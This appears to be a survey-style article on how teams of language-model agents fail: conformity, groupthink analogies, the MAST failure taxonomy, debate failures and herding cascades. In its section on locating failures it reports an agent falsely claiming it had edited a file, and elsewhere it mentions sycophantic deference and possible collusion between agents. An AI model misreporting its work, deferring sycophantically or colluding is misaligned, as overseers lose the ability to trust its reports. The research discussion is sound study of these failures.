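# Team pathologies in multi-agent language model systems

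## Agent teams and the human group failures they are compared with

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that work together on a task. Each program, or agent, runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agents may argue over an answer, divide a job into parts or check one another's output, and companies now sell such teams for programming and research. People build these teams hoping they will do better than a single agent, but they often do worse. Researchers tend to describe these failures with terms from social psychology, such as conformity, groupthink, social loafing and diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists coined those terms for people, who tire, want approval and fear ridicule. Researchers disagree about how much the terms explain in software, and the disagreement matters in practice because a failure caused by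 something like timidity needs a different fix from one caused by badly organised files.

### Agents and the wiring of teams

On its own, a language model takes in text, returns text and keeps no memory of the exchange. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how developers turn such a model into an agent by adding memory, planning and tools and running it in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant items from memory, reasons about them, picks an action (such as a web search or a file edit), carries it out and stores the result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent more briefly as a language model using tools autonomously in a loop. The text the model receives at a given step is its context, which has a maximum length. Two agents with identical training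 can therefore differ in what they have read.

A team is several agents with a shared goal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a team by four parts: the agents, the environment they act in, who can message whom, and a policy for combining answers and deciding when to stop.

In multi-agent debate, agents of equal standing answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own for one or more rounds, until they agree or an outside rule such as a vote decides the answer. In a manager-and-workers team, a lead agent splits the job, assigns the parts and merges the results, and the workers normally talk only to the lead. In a pipeline, a planner breaks the question into steps, each agent does one step and passes a message to the next, and a last agent writes the answer. Agents with a shared workspace read and edit the same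 files, sometimes choosing their own tasks from a list, so much of their communication happens through the files. In what Kim and colleagues call an independent team, agents answer alone and a program collects the answers. This team makes a good control because none of its errors can come from conversation between agents.

Commercial products mix these patterns. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a lead agent delegates to teammates that work in parallel and also coordinate with each other (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). This communication adds overhead. If every agent can write to every other, five agents have ten channels, and the number grows with roughly the square of the team's size. Kim and colleagues measured overheads, relative to a lone agent, of 58% for independent teams, 263% for debate, 285% for a manager with workers, and 515% for a manager whose workers also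 communicate with each other.

### Why build a team, and what to compare it with

The obvious reason to use a team of agents is speed. In an example from Anthropic, a single agent searching slowly and in sequence failed to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, but a lead agent that divided the task among workers succeeded. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, *n* workers can speed up a job by a factor of at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*), where *p* is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If half the work can run in parallel, adding workers can at most double the speed. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, timed teams of up to five agents on programming jobs and found, as the law predicts, that highly parallel jobs gained most from extra agents and largely serial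 ones gained almost nothing.

Another reason to use a team is that each agent has its own context. A worker can read a hundred pages and return a paragraph, which leaves the lead agent's context free for the problem as a whole. A second agent can also catch the first one's mistakes, but only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

Anthropic reports that a lead agent with workers beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. The same post reports that teams used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while agents in general used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A good part of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from using more tokens.

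Agent teams should therefore be compared with a single-agent baseline, the same model doing the same task alone, preferably on the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the number of tokens each system could spend on thinking and set questions that require chaining several facts together. At 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct across models and question sets, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for a pipeline. These margins are small enough to call a tie, so the teams' extra machinery did not improve accuracy at that budget. Debate was ahead at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning.

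Tran and Kiela also argue that a lone agent should do as well as a team. Let *C* be everything in the agent's context, *M* the messages a team writes from it, and *Y* the right answer. Because *M* is made only from *C*, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives I(*Y*;*C*) ≥ I(*Y*;*M*), which means the messages cannot carry more information about the answer than the context does. A perfect reader of *C* therefore never does worse than a perfect reader of *M*. But models are not perfect readers. When the context grows long or cluttered, a lone agent may miss something that a good summary would have included, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those cases. The inequality also does not cover a worker that fetches new documents, since those were never in *C*.

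Whether a team helps seems to depend more on the kind of task than on any general rule about teams. Across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with computing budgets matched, Kim and colleagues found average results ranging from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70.0% worse. Teams gained most in financial analysis, which can be split into separate lines of enquiry. In a Minecraft crafting game that required planning, every team structure did worse than the single agent. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A managed team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. This failure does not resemble groupthink. A team can do worse than a single agent because the task should not have been divided, and that possibility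 has to be weighed against any social explanation.

### The human findings

In the best-known study of conformity, *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a student among six to eight others and asked which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects followed the majority in 36.8% of their answers, though about a quarter of them never did. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but fifteen opponents produced no more errors than three. A single truthful ally cut the errors to a quarter. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the finding in Bern, where subjects followed the majority in 33% of answers, or 25% when paid for correct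 ones. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average of 25%.

Why did people yield? Some told Asch that they had concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Others took their disagreement as a sign of some defect that they had to hide. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave the two motives names. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about the world. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, whatever one believes. Their subjects each faced a wrong majority on 24 trials. Sitting face to face, they made 7.08 errors on average in the majority's direction; behind partitions, answering by push-button, they made 5.92. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors went *up*, to 12.47, and nearly half of those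 subjects mentioned an obligation to the other members. Writing down an answer before hearing the others brought the face-to-face figure down to 1.67. So approval matters, yet most of the effect outlived the loss of an audience. (Some subjects, admittedly, never realised that they were anonymous.)

Groupthink is a looser idea. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced it in 1971 to explain how capable advisers make disastrous decisions together. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Janis held that highly cohesive groups seek agreement so strongly that they suppress critical inquiry. He cited the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor, the escalations in Korea and Vietnam, and the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs. Members are motivated by attachment to the group and its unanimity. Janis's *Group think* lists eight symptoms, including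 a shared illusion of invulnerability that leads members to ignore clear warnings. He drew these symptoms from historical cases, not experiments. An overview published by EBSCO notes the irony that the theory was widely accepted without much evidence, though it warns against that kind of consensus.

The hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, lets experimenters measure part of what Janis complained about. Every member of a group receives the facts that favour a mediocre option, but each fact that favours the best option goes to only one member. The group can find the best option only by pooling its facts. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise later research as showing that people mostly repeat what everyone already knows, and that they find the best option significantly less often than groups whose members all see everything. Attachment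 to first impressions explains some of this, but some follows from probability alone, even if no member is timid or eager to please. If each of *n* members independently mentions any fact they hold with probability *p*, a fact that all of them hold comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a fact that only one holds comes up with probability *p*. For four members and *p* = 0.3, these probabilities are 76% and 30%.

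Work on social loafing goes back to Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who had men pull on ropes in the 1880s and found that the pull per man fell as the group grew. Eight men together pulled about half as hard as the sum of their individual pulls. The men may have tried less hard in a group or failed to pull at the same moment. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated the two explanations by asking blindfolded students in headphones to shout, sometimes telling them that others were shouting too when they were alone. The students shouted at 82% of their solo volume when they believed one other person was shouting and at 74% when they believed five others were. Poor coordination could not explain the drop, because no one else was shouting. The usual explanation is that people find effort tiring and get little credit for it when no one can identify their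 share. Loafing decreases when each person's output is identifiable.

John Darley and Latané studied a different failure, in which people do not act at all. In their 1968 experiment, students talked over an intercom, and one of them appeared to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they alone could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. They called this diffusion of responsibility. The blame for doing nothing is spread over everyone present, and each person can assume that someone else has already acted.

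### Three readings and four tests

Suppose a debate among agents ends in the wrong answer, and one agent had the right answer but dropped it. The human-like reading is that the model has a disposition resembling a human one, whether from human writing or from later training, and that social cues such as a majority or a confident teammate trigger it. The design reading is that the fault lies in how someone specified the system. For example, the instructions may have required consensus, or the message format may have passed on answers without the reasons for them. The redundancy reading is that the agents are near-copies, so the majority made the same mistake and would have won a vote without any discussion. Each reading can be right about a different failure. Agents that overwrite each other's files may do so for different reasons than agents that share a misconception, and both failures can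 occur in a single run.

Four tests help to tell the readings apart.

| Test | Human-like reading | Design reading | Redundancy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the social cue | The effect fades | It stays until someone changes the faulty rule | It stays even if agents never exchange a message |
| Compare with human numbers | The pattern matches, for example levelling off at three opponents | A match would be an accident | Errors coincide more than people's do |
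| Try remedies | What helps people helps: an ally, anonymity, identifiable work | Clear assignments, file locks and better message formats help | Different models or different information help |
| Use stronger models | No fixed trend; training matters more than skill | It shrinks where a capable agent can work round the gap | It stays, or grows if stronger models err alike |

An experimenter can remove the social cue by showing an agent the same wrong answers labelled as extracts from a document instead of as other agents' answers. Studies of people similarly compare public with private answers, but usually across different groups of subjects. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* explains that this makes the comparison less sensitive. With a model, the experimenter can run the same question under both conditions. The result is still hard to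 interpret. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects kept conforming when they answered behind partitions, so an agent that conforms without the social cue could still be acting as people do, by treating the answers as information.

An agent that switches to its peers' answer could also be acting sensibly. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 70% of the time. If three independent peers all disagree with an agent, it should switch, because the odds favour their answer by (0.7/0.3)², or more than five to one. If the three peers are copies of one another that always fail together, they count as one vote, so the odds are even and switching gains nothing. The agent may have no way of telling whether its peers are independent.

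Comparisons with human groups are more informative when they look at the pattern of results rather than the overall rate. Human conformity rates range from about 25% to 37%, so agents could match them by chance, and a model's training data may well include descriptions of Asch's experiments. It would be stronger evidence of similarity if an ally cut agents' errors to a quarter of their usual rate, or if some agents never yielded while others nearly always did. Statistical comparisons of whole groups can add to this by measuring how much members' errors overlap.

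Remedies give the most usable evidence so far, and some of it favours the design reading. Mieczkowski and colleagues let some teams choose their own programming tasks and assigned the tasks in advance for others. The self-organising teams edited the same files at the same time and started on functions before the code they depended on existed. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, against 1.36 for the teams with fixed assignments, and their median number of failed tests was 19, against 4. Fixed assignment meant longer waits for the slowest member, but it removed the conflicts without any social intervention. Better instructions also reduced duplicated work at Anthropic. When workers were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated current supply chains. The remedy was a fuller brief from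 the lead agent. Other remedies fit either reading. Having agents commit to an answer before they read the others' is a change of procedure, but it also worked on Deutsch and Gerard's students.

A team's gain over a single agent is a misleading measure of whether stronger models avoid these failures. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent already solves more than about 45% of a task. That can happen even if the agents treat each other the same way as before, because a higher baseline leaves less for a team to add. A better measure is how often the failures themselves occur, such as an agent abandoning a correct answer or withholding a fact that the others need. On hidden profiles, at least, Babu and colleagues cite tests of 15 models in which neither size nor general reasoning strength reliably predicted whether a team would pool what its members knew.

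## Taxonomies built from the records of failed runs

To count failures, researchers need a list of failure types, which they usually build by reading traces. A trace is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and output. Later researchers often start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which attributes failures mainly to the design of the systems. A 2026 taxonomy of failed debates instead lists mostly hasty agreement and missed corrections, problems much more like those of a human committee. The two taxonomies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of team and their results depend a good deal on how their labels are worded.

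### Building MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that popular open-source multi-agent systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the system and the test. Six annotators read 150 traces from five of these systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing code, AG2 pairs agents on mathematics problems, and in AppWorld a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Spotify.

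The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent over 20 hours on them. The annotators used grounded theory, a qualitative research method that starts without hypotheses. They wrote a short note on each thing that went wrong (open coding), compared notes across systems, merged those that described the same fault, and stopped when further traces showed nothing new.

A list like this is only useful if different people apply it the same way. Three annotators therefore labelled five traces independently, discussed every disagreement, and reworded, merged or dropped categories as needed. They did this three times with fresh traces, and the discussions took about ten hours. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is how often two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement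 and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds.

Labelling more than a thousand traces by hand was not feasible at this pace, so the team used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained the trace, the definitions and some examples that people had labelled. On held-out traces, o1 agreed with the annotators on 94% of decisions. Kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have given agreement on about 74% of decisions. Chance agreement was this high because most failures are absent from most traces, and two labellers who usually answer "absent" will usually agree. o1 missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were ones that people had not marked.

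The annotators also applied the finished list to two systems not used to develop it, Magentic-One and OpenManus, and reached a kappa of 0.79. Cemri and colleagues then used o1 to label 1,642 traces from all seven systems and released the result as MAST-Data.

### The fourteen failure modes

The shares below come from the October 2025 version of the paper; earlier versions give different ones.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
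|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task | The work breaks the task's constraints or requirements | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role | An agent steps outside its assigned role and may act like another agent | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo finished steps | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out and the conversation returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
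| Unaware of stopping conditions | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.4%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and may lose progress | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that others need | 0.85% |
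| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told or advised it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action does not match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The run ends before agents have met the goals or exchanged what they need | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of a check | 8.2% |
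| Incorrect verification | Agents do not adequately validate crucial information or decisions | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all failure labels, not of runs. One run can have several labels, so step repetition may well occur in far more than 15.7% of runs.

The heading "system design issues" implies a cause. When a user asked ChatDev for a Wordle game without a fixed word list, it wrote one with a fixed word list. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that the system interprets requests badly, but it could equally be the underlying model, GPT-4o, failing to follow an instruction. They acknowledge that disobedience may come from poorly designed roles and workflow, poor instructions from the user, or the limits of the model. They were looking for failures that better design might reduce, which is a sensible aim, but it means that the 44.2% does not measure how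 often design was at fault.

Most of the leading modes do not require a team either. A lone agent can repeat a step, disobey its task, act against its own reasoning or fail to stop, and those four modes account for 53.1% of the labels. Only three modes strictly require a second agent: taking over another's role, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they account for 4.25% of the labels. Adding conversation resets and failures to ask for clarification raises the total to 13.25%. MAST-Data contains no single-agent runs, so it cannot be used to determine how many of the remaining failures the same model would have produced alone.

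Most of the seven systems divide up the work, so their agents seldom answer the same question and have little opportunity to conform. Their records therefore don't show that conformity is rare in agent teams generally.

### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also used their findings to repair ChatDev. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed, leaving some of the user's requirements unaddressed. In one repair, they rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and told the testing agent to look for edge cases. In the other, they turned ChatDev's one-way workflow into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

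On 32 programming tasks, such as a chess game and a body-mass calculator, the original ChatDev succeeded on 8 (25.0%). The new instructions raised this to 11 (34.4%) and the loop to 13 (40.6%). Even the larger gain could be luck. If the loop fixed five programs and broke none, and fixes and breaks were equally likely, all five changes would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the same repairs added only 0.7 and 1.9 points to a baseline of 89.6%.

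Repairs to AG2's mathematics team had mixed results too. A clearer prompt with a verification step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%, a gain that chance could explain. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by between four and five points. Design therefore seems to make some difference when the model is held fixed. It is harder to say which part of the design matters, since the first ChatDev repair changed both who could end a conversation and what the tester looked for.

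### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST. They base this on these gains and on research on organisations where capable people fail because the structure is bad. The gains are weak support, because they suggest that design helps a given model, but a better model could still help more.

A different part of the same paper offers a more direct test. The team ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much weaker CodeLlama-7B, collecting 100 runs of each combination. These are the numbers of runs in which some of the failures occurred:

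| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Unaware of stopping conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Incorrect verification | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |
| Premature termination | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

In ChatDev, the better model nearly eliminated derailment and cut faulty verification from 69 runs to 12, with no change to the design. It did not reduce step repetition or the failure to stop. The same model almost always stopped when it should in MetaGPT, so ChatDev's workflow probably causes those two problems. ChatDev's agents review and test code in successive phases, though, and o1 may have counted some of that as needless repetition. In MetaGPT, premature termination became more common with the better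 model. The conjecture seems right for some failure modes and wrong for others, and a single total would not show the difference.

Among the stronger models, GPT-4o produced 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same MetaGPT design. The choice of model therefore had a large effect on the number of failures in this category, even though its name attributes them to the system.

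### How far to trust the labels

Nearly all the labels in MAST-Data come from o1. The set that three people labelled in full has only 21 traces. The teams ran on models from 2023 to early 2025, so the failure shares describe agents that are now well out of date. The results for Qwen suggest that the mix of failures changes a lot as models improve.

A newer judge model also labels traces differently from o1. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the original judging prompt to gpt-5.4 and compared its labels with MAST's on 851 traces. The macro-F1 was 0.363, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure gives each failure mode a score that reflects both missed and false labels, then averages the scores. Rare modes pull the average down, since each counts as much as a common one and several have fewer than twenty examples. The score also doesn't show which model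 was wrong. Still, people using the taxonomy reached a kappa of 0.88, so a capable model applying it ought to match MAST's labels more closely.

Liu and colleagues found a strong statistical association between a team's communication structure and the types of failure in its traces. In the MAST traces they used, however, each system had a different structure. ChatDev passed work down a chain, Magentic-One ran everything through a central agent, and MetaGPT's agents shared a pool of messages. The association could therefore come from other differences between the three systems, such as their prompts or tasks.

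Cemri and colleagues report that some failures, including withholding information and failing to stop, occur almost entirely in unsuccessful runs, whereas poor verification is also common in successful ones. But their percentages appear to come from only about 30 runs per system, which would mean that failing to stop occurred in two unsuccessful runs of each system and withholding information in one.

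Whether a run counts as a failure can depend on how it is scored. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scored one team's answers to mathematics problems and found an accuracy of 79.0% when a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, but 25.6% under a fixed text-matching rule. In samples checked by hand, the model-based scoring agreed with people over 98% of the time, and the best of the fixed rules agreed 65% of the time. A taxonomy of runs marked as failures by such a text-matching rule would include many in which nothing had gone wrong.

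### What goes wrong in debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates, in which agents can sway one another. Teams of three, five or seven agents, running on open models of various sizes, answered questions on finance, medicine, ethics and general knowledge, and wrote code. Most debates lasted no more than five rounds, and agents shared confidence scores and explanations along with their answers. If they still disagreed at the end, a moderator picked an answer. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

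The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance and had small language models fill in the detail. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed debate, tagged three to eight faults with supporting evidence, and sorted the tags into the categories. Tags that fitted none of the categories were clustered, and another model reviewed the clusters for possible new labels. As a check, three annotators who had not yet seen the taxonomy described in their own words what had gone wrong in each of 200 traces. Of the faults they named, 93.4% matched one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

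| Category | What happens | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | The group does not detect or repair an error, or loses a better answer it already had | 94.9% |
| Consensus or decision | The group agrees too early, drifts to a wrong majority or settles badly in some other way | 83.4% |
| Coordination | Roles, turn-taking or the moderator cause the failure or make it worse | 53.0% |
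| Tools and evidence | Agents do not find, interpret, share or check evidence properly | 44.5% |
| Reasoning and understanding | An agent misreads the task or draws an invalid inference | 43.3% |
| Communication | Agents do not properly exchange, challenge or answer each other's reasoning | 14.2% |

These percentages are shares of debates, and most debates fall into several categories. The 94.9% at the top is less informative than it looks, because every debate in the sample had at least one chance to revise and still ended wrong. Nearly all of them therefore failed to recover almost by definition.

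The comparison with successful debates is more useful. Pitre and colleagues took 500 debates that had ended correctly and had a model list any errors without knowing the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them, and 2.4 on average. Reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures (35% each), and errors with tools and evidence were about as common in one as in the other. But persistent wrong framing, where agents carry on with a flawed interpretation after a correction has appeared, was 7.5 times as common in failures (60%) as in successes (8%). Premature consensus, where agents agree without independently checking the answer, was 3.5 times as common in failures (71%) as in successes (20%).

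Both ratios are probably too high. The prompt for labelling the failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, and a labeller told that an answer is wrong will more readily call the agreement premature. Pitre and colleagues accept this and interpret only the large gaps. The 7.5 ratio also has a problem of its own, because a group that keeps a wrong framing can hardly reach the right answer. Premature consensus is less affected, since agents can also rush to agree on a correct answer, so the smaller ratio may be more informative.

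The researchers compared set-ups that answered the same questions but differed in one respect, and found that access to evidence affected failures most. On two sets of questions that require chaining facts together, letting agents use supporting documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. It also made premature consensus and wrong framing less common, which is hard to explain if agents fail in these ways because they are too timid to speak up or too stubborn to back down. The redundancy reading predicts this result, because if five copies of a model all lack the same fact and make the same plausible guess, their debate will look like premature consensus even though none of them pressured the others.

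Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but larger groups more often overrode a minority that had been right at the start. When a minority started out right, the final answer was right in about 41% of cases with three agents and about 12% with seven. Part of this drop may be due to group size alone, since a correct minority faces two opponents in a group of three and up to six in a group of seven.

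Adding a supervisor made groups switch back and forth less but did not reduce failures overall. Explicit roles had no detectable effect either. Teams with roles scored 71% on HotpotQA, one of the fact-chaining tests, against 39% for teams that saw only the question. But one role, the evidence reader, had access to supporting documents, and the gain probably came from those.

Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. That fits a social explanation, though it would also happen if agents merely treated each other's answers as evidence. Agents became more confident as debates went on, by 10.5 points out of 100 in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 in those that ended with a right one.

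A collection of failures also gives a one-sided picture of debate. Across all runs, the final answer was right more often than the first-round majority on five of the six non-coding question sets. On HotpotQA, for example, accuracy rose from 41% to 61%. The exception was ethics, where debate lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 61.5%. Experiments that control what each agent sees are a better guide than any taxonomy to why agents abandon correct answers, because they can isolate the causes.

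### Other ways to sort failures

Some researchers classify hand-offs between agents rather than whole runs. AgentAsk, described by Qi and colleagues, sorts hand-off errors into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. Roughly, these mean that the message lacks needed information, its terms shift in meaning, its content is wrong, or the receiving agent can't do what it asks. AgentAsk also learns when an agent should stop and ask for clarification before an error spreads. Its categories reveal little about conformity, since agents in a debate can receive every message intact and still persuade each other of a wrong answer.

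Other frameworks, such as Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), come from analysis rather than from coding a set of traces. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, also takes this approach. It sorts deployments by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular, as on the open internet. For each, it covers what could go wrong and who could act. This method can include dangers that hardly appear in existing traces, such as collusion between agents of rival companies, but it cannot show how often they occur. The agent teams studied for MAST and the debate taxonomy all belong to the simplest case, in which one party controls every agent.

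Reid and colleagues caution that when they write that agents plan, negotiate or collude, they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and imply nothing about human-like understanding or intent. Failure labels need the same caveat, but it is seldom stated.

### Finding the agent and the step

A label names the kind of failure, but a developer who wants to fix it also needs to know which agent went wrong and when. The problem often becomes visible elsewhere in the run. In one HyperAgent run from Cemri and colleagues, the editing agent reported that it had changed a file when it had not. The failure surfaced only when another agent ran a test and found the old code still in place.

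Automated failure attribution is the task of tracing such errors to their source. In Qi and colleagues' definition, a method receives the system's configuration, the user's request and the trace of a failed run, and returns the responsible agent and the step at which it introduced the error. The first benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failure records with human annotations. Early methods had a general-purpose model read the whole trace, but such models perform poorly on long, complicated traces and do worse when the trace is incomplete.

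Two later methods, AgenTracer and Aegis, plant known errors in runs and train a model to find them. This provides many examples in which the error is known, though planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Another approach, borrowed from software debugging, repeats a task many times and looks for steps that appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones. DoVer tests a suspected step by changing it, replaying the run and comparing the outcomes.

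Only the last of these methods tests a cause directly. Most methods also assume that each failure has a single cause, as Qi and colleagues point out. That assumption is doubtful because the failed debates Pitre and colleagues studied usually contain several errors at once. If an agent makes a mistake and a reviewer misses it, correcting either error might have saved the run.

### One trace, several labels

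An example from Cemri and colleagues shows how much the choice of label matters. A painter has 12 rooms to paint, each takes 7 hours, and 5 are finished, so the remaining work will take 7 × 7 = 49 hours. An agent calculated this correctly, then subtracted 35 hours for the rooms already painted and answered 14. Next it was asked to review another agent's solution, which reached 49. The agent went through the solution step by step and objected to a calculation error that did not exist, but agreed that the painter needed 49 more hours. It rated its confidence in this review 10 out of 10, then submitted 14 as its answer.

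The annotators chose two labels, "ignored other agent's input" and "incorrect verification". The word "ignored" suggests stubbornness, which favours the human-like reading. "Reasoning–action mismatch" would fit just as well, because the final answer contradicts what the agent had just written. That label would place the fault in a single model that can't keep its conclusions consistent. A designer might blame the procedure, which asked the agent to review the other solution instead of comparing it with its own. The redundancy reading fits worst, because the other agent had the right answer and so the two did not share a mistake.

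The debate taxonomy has the same problem on a larger scale. Pitre and colleagues labelled 1,053 failed debates "social convergence without verification", meaning that agents agreed because others agreed. They labelled one "sycophancy", meaning that an agent deferred to or agreed with others instead of evaluating the claim independently. The definitions overlap so heavily that slightly different instructions might have led the labelling model to attribute a third of all failures to sycophancy.

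Even careful labelling can't establish why a run failed, because a trace records only what happened, and identifying a cause requires knowing what would have happened under different conditions. To find out why the agent in the painter example answered 14, someone would have to rerun the exchange with changes, and do so many times because a model's output varies from run to run. If the agent accepted 49 when the second solution came from a textbook instead of another agent, the social setting mattered. If it accepted 49 when the instructions required it to compare the two answers before choosing, a change of procedure would be enough to prevent the error. If it contradicted itself just as often when reviewing its own work alone, the failure had little to do with being in a team.

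## Debate experiments: when agents give up correct answers

Debates suit controlled experiments because the questions have known answers, each agent answers before seeing the others' answers, and an experimenter can change what the agent reads next. These experiments leave little doubt that agents often give up correct answers after reading wrong ones. It is less clear how much of this the other agents cause, because models also change their answers when nobody has disagreed with them.

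### How a cascade forms

In one possible debate, five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer a multiple-choice question. In the first round, three choose the correct answer, A, and two choose B. Each agent then reads the other four agents' answers and reasoning and answers again. An agent that chose A has two allies, and with two allies it abandons a correct answer about 25% of the time. If one A agent switches and both B agents keep their answer, B leads three to two. Each remaining A agent then has one ally and a 61% chance of switching. If one of them switches, the last has no allies and a 96% chance of switching. If it also switches, the debate ends with five votes for B, even though three agents started with the right answer. Someone reading the trace would probably call this premature consensus.

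*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured these percentages over a single round of revision, so chaining them over several rounds is only an illustration. The example is also an unlikely case. A wrong agent with one peer that shares its answer and at least one correct peer switches to the right answer about 73% of the time, so a correct majority usually persuades the others. A cascade needs an early switch to a wrong answer, after which each switch makes the next more likely.

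An agent that switches also writes a new argument for the other agents to read in the next round, but that argument may have had little to do with the switch. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. When the small open model Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the eventual one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer while working alone. Two other small models showed the same gap, though it was narrower in Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the reasons in a debate transcript therefore seem to come after the decision they are supposed to explain. They still influence other agents, since Batra and colleagues also found that a peer's reasoning moved agents more than its bare answer did.

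Cascades can form even when agents exchange no arguments. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download after seeing how often others had downloaded each one. Agents took turns looking over the titles of 48 new songs, reading the lyrics of four and recommending any they liked. Some agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. In 12 of 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal to agents who saw no counts. When the list also ranked songs by popularity, this was true of all 13 models.

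People's later choices drifted back towards the songs' underlying appeal in 15 of 16 trials, but the agents' choices did not do so consistently. Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when the list was ranked. The comparison with people is rough, because they heard the songs and the agents only read the words.

### Accuracy before and after debate

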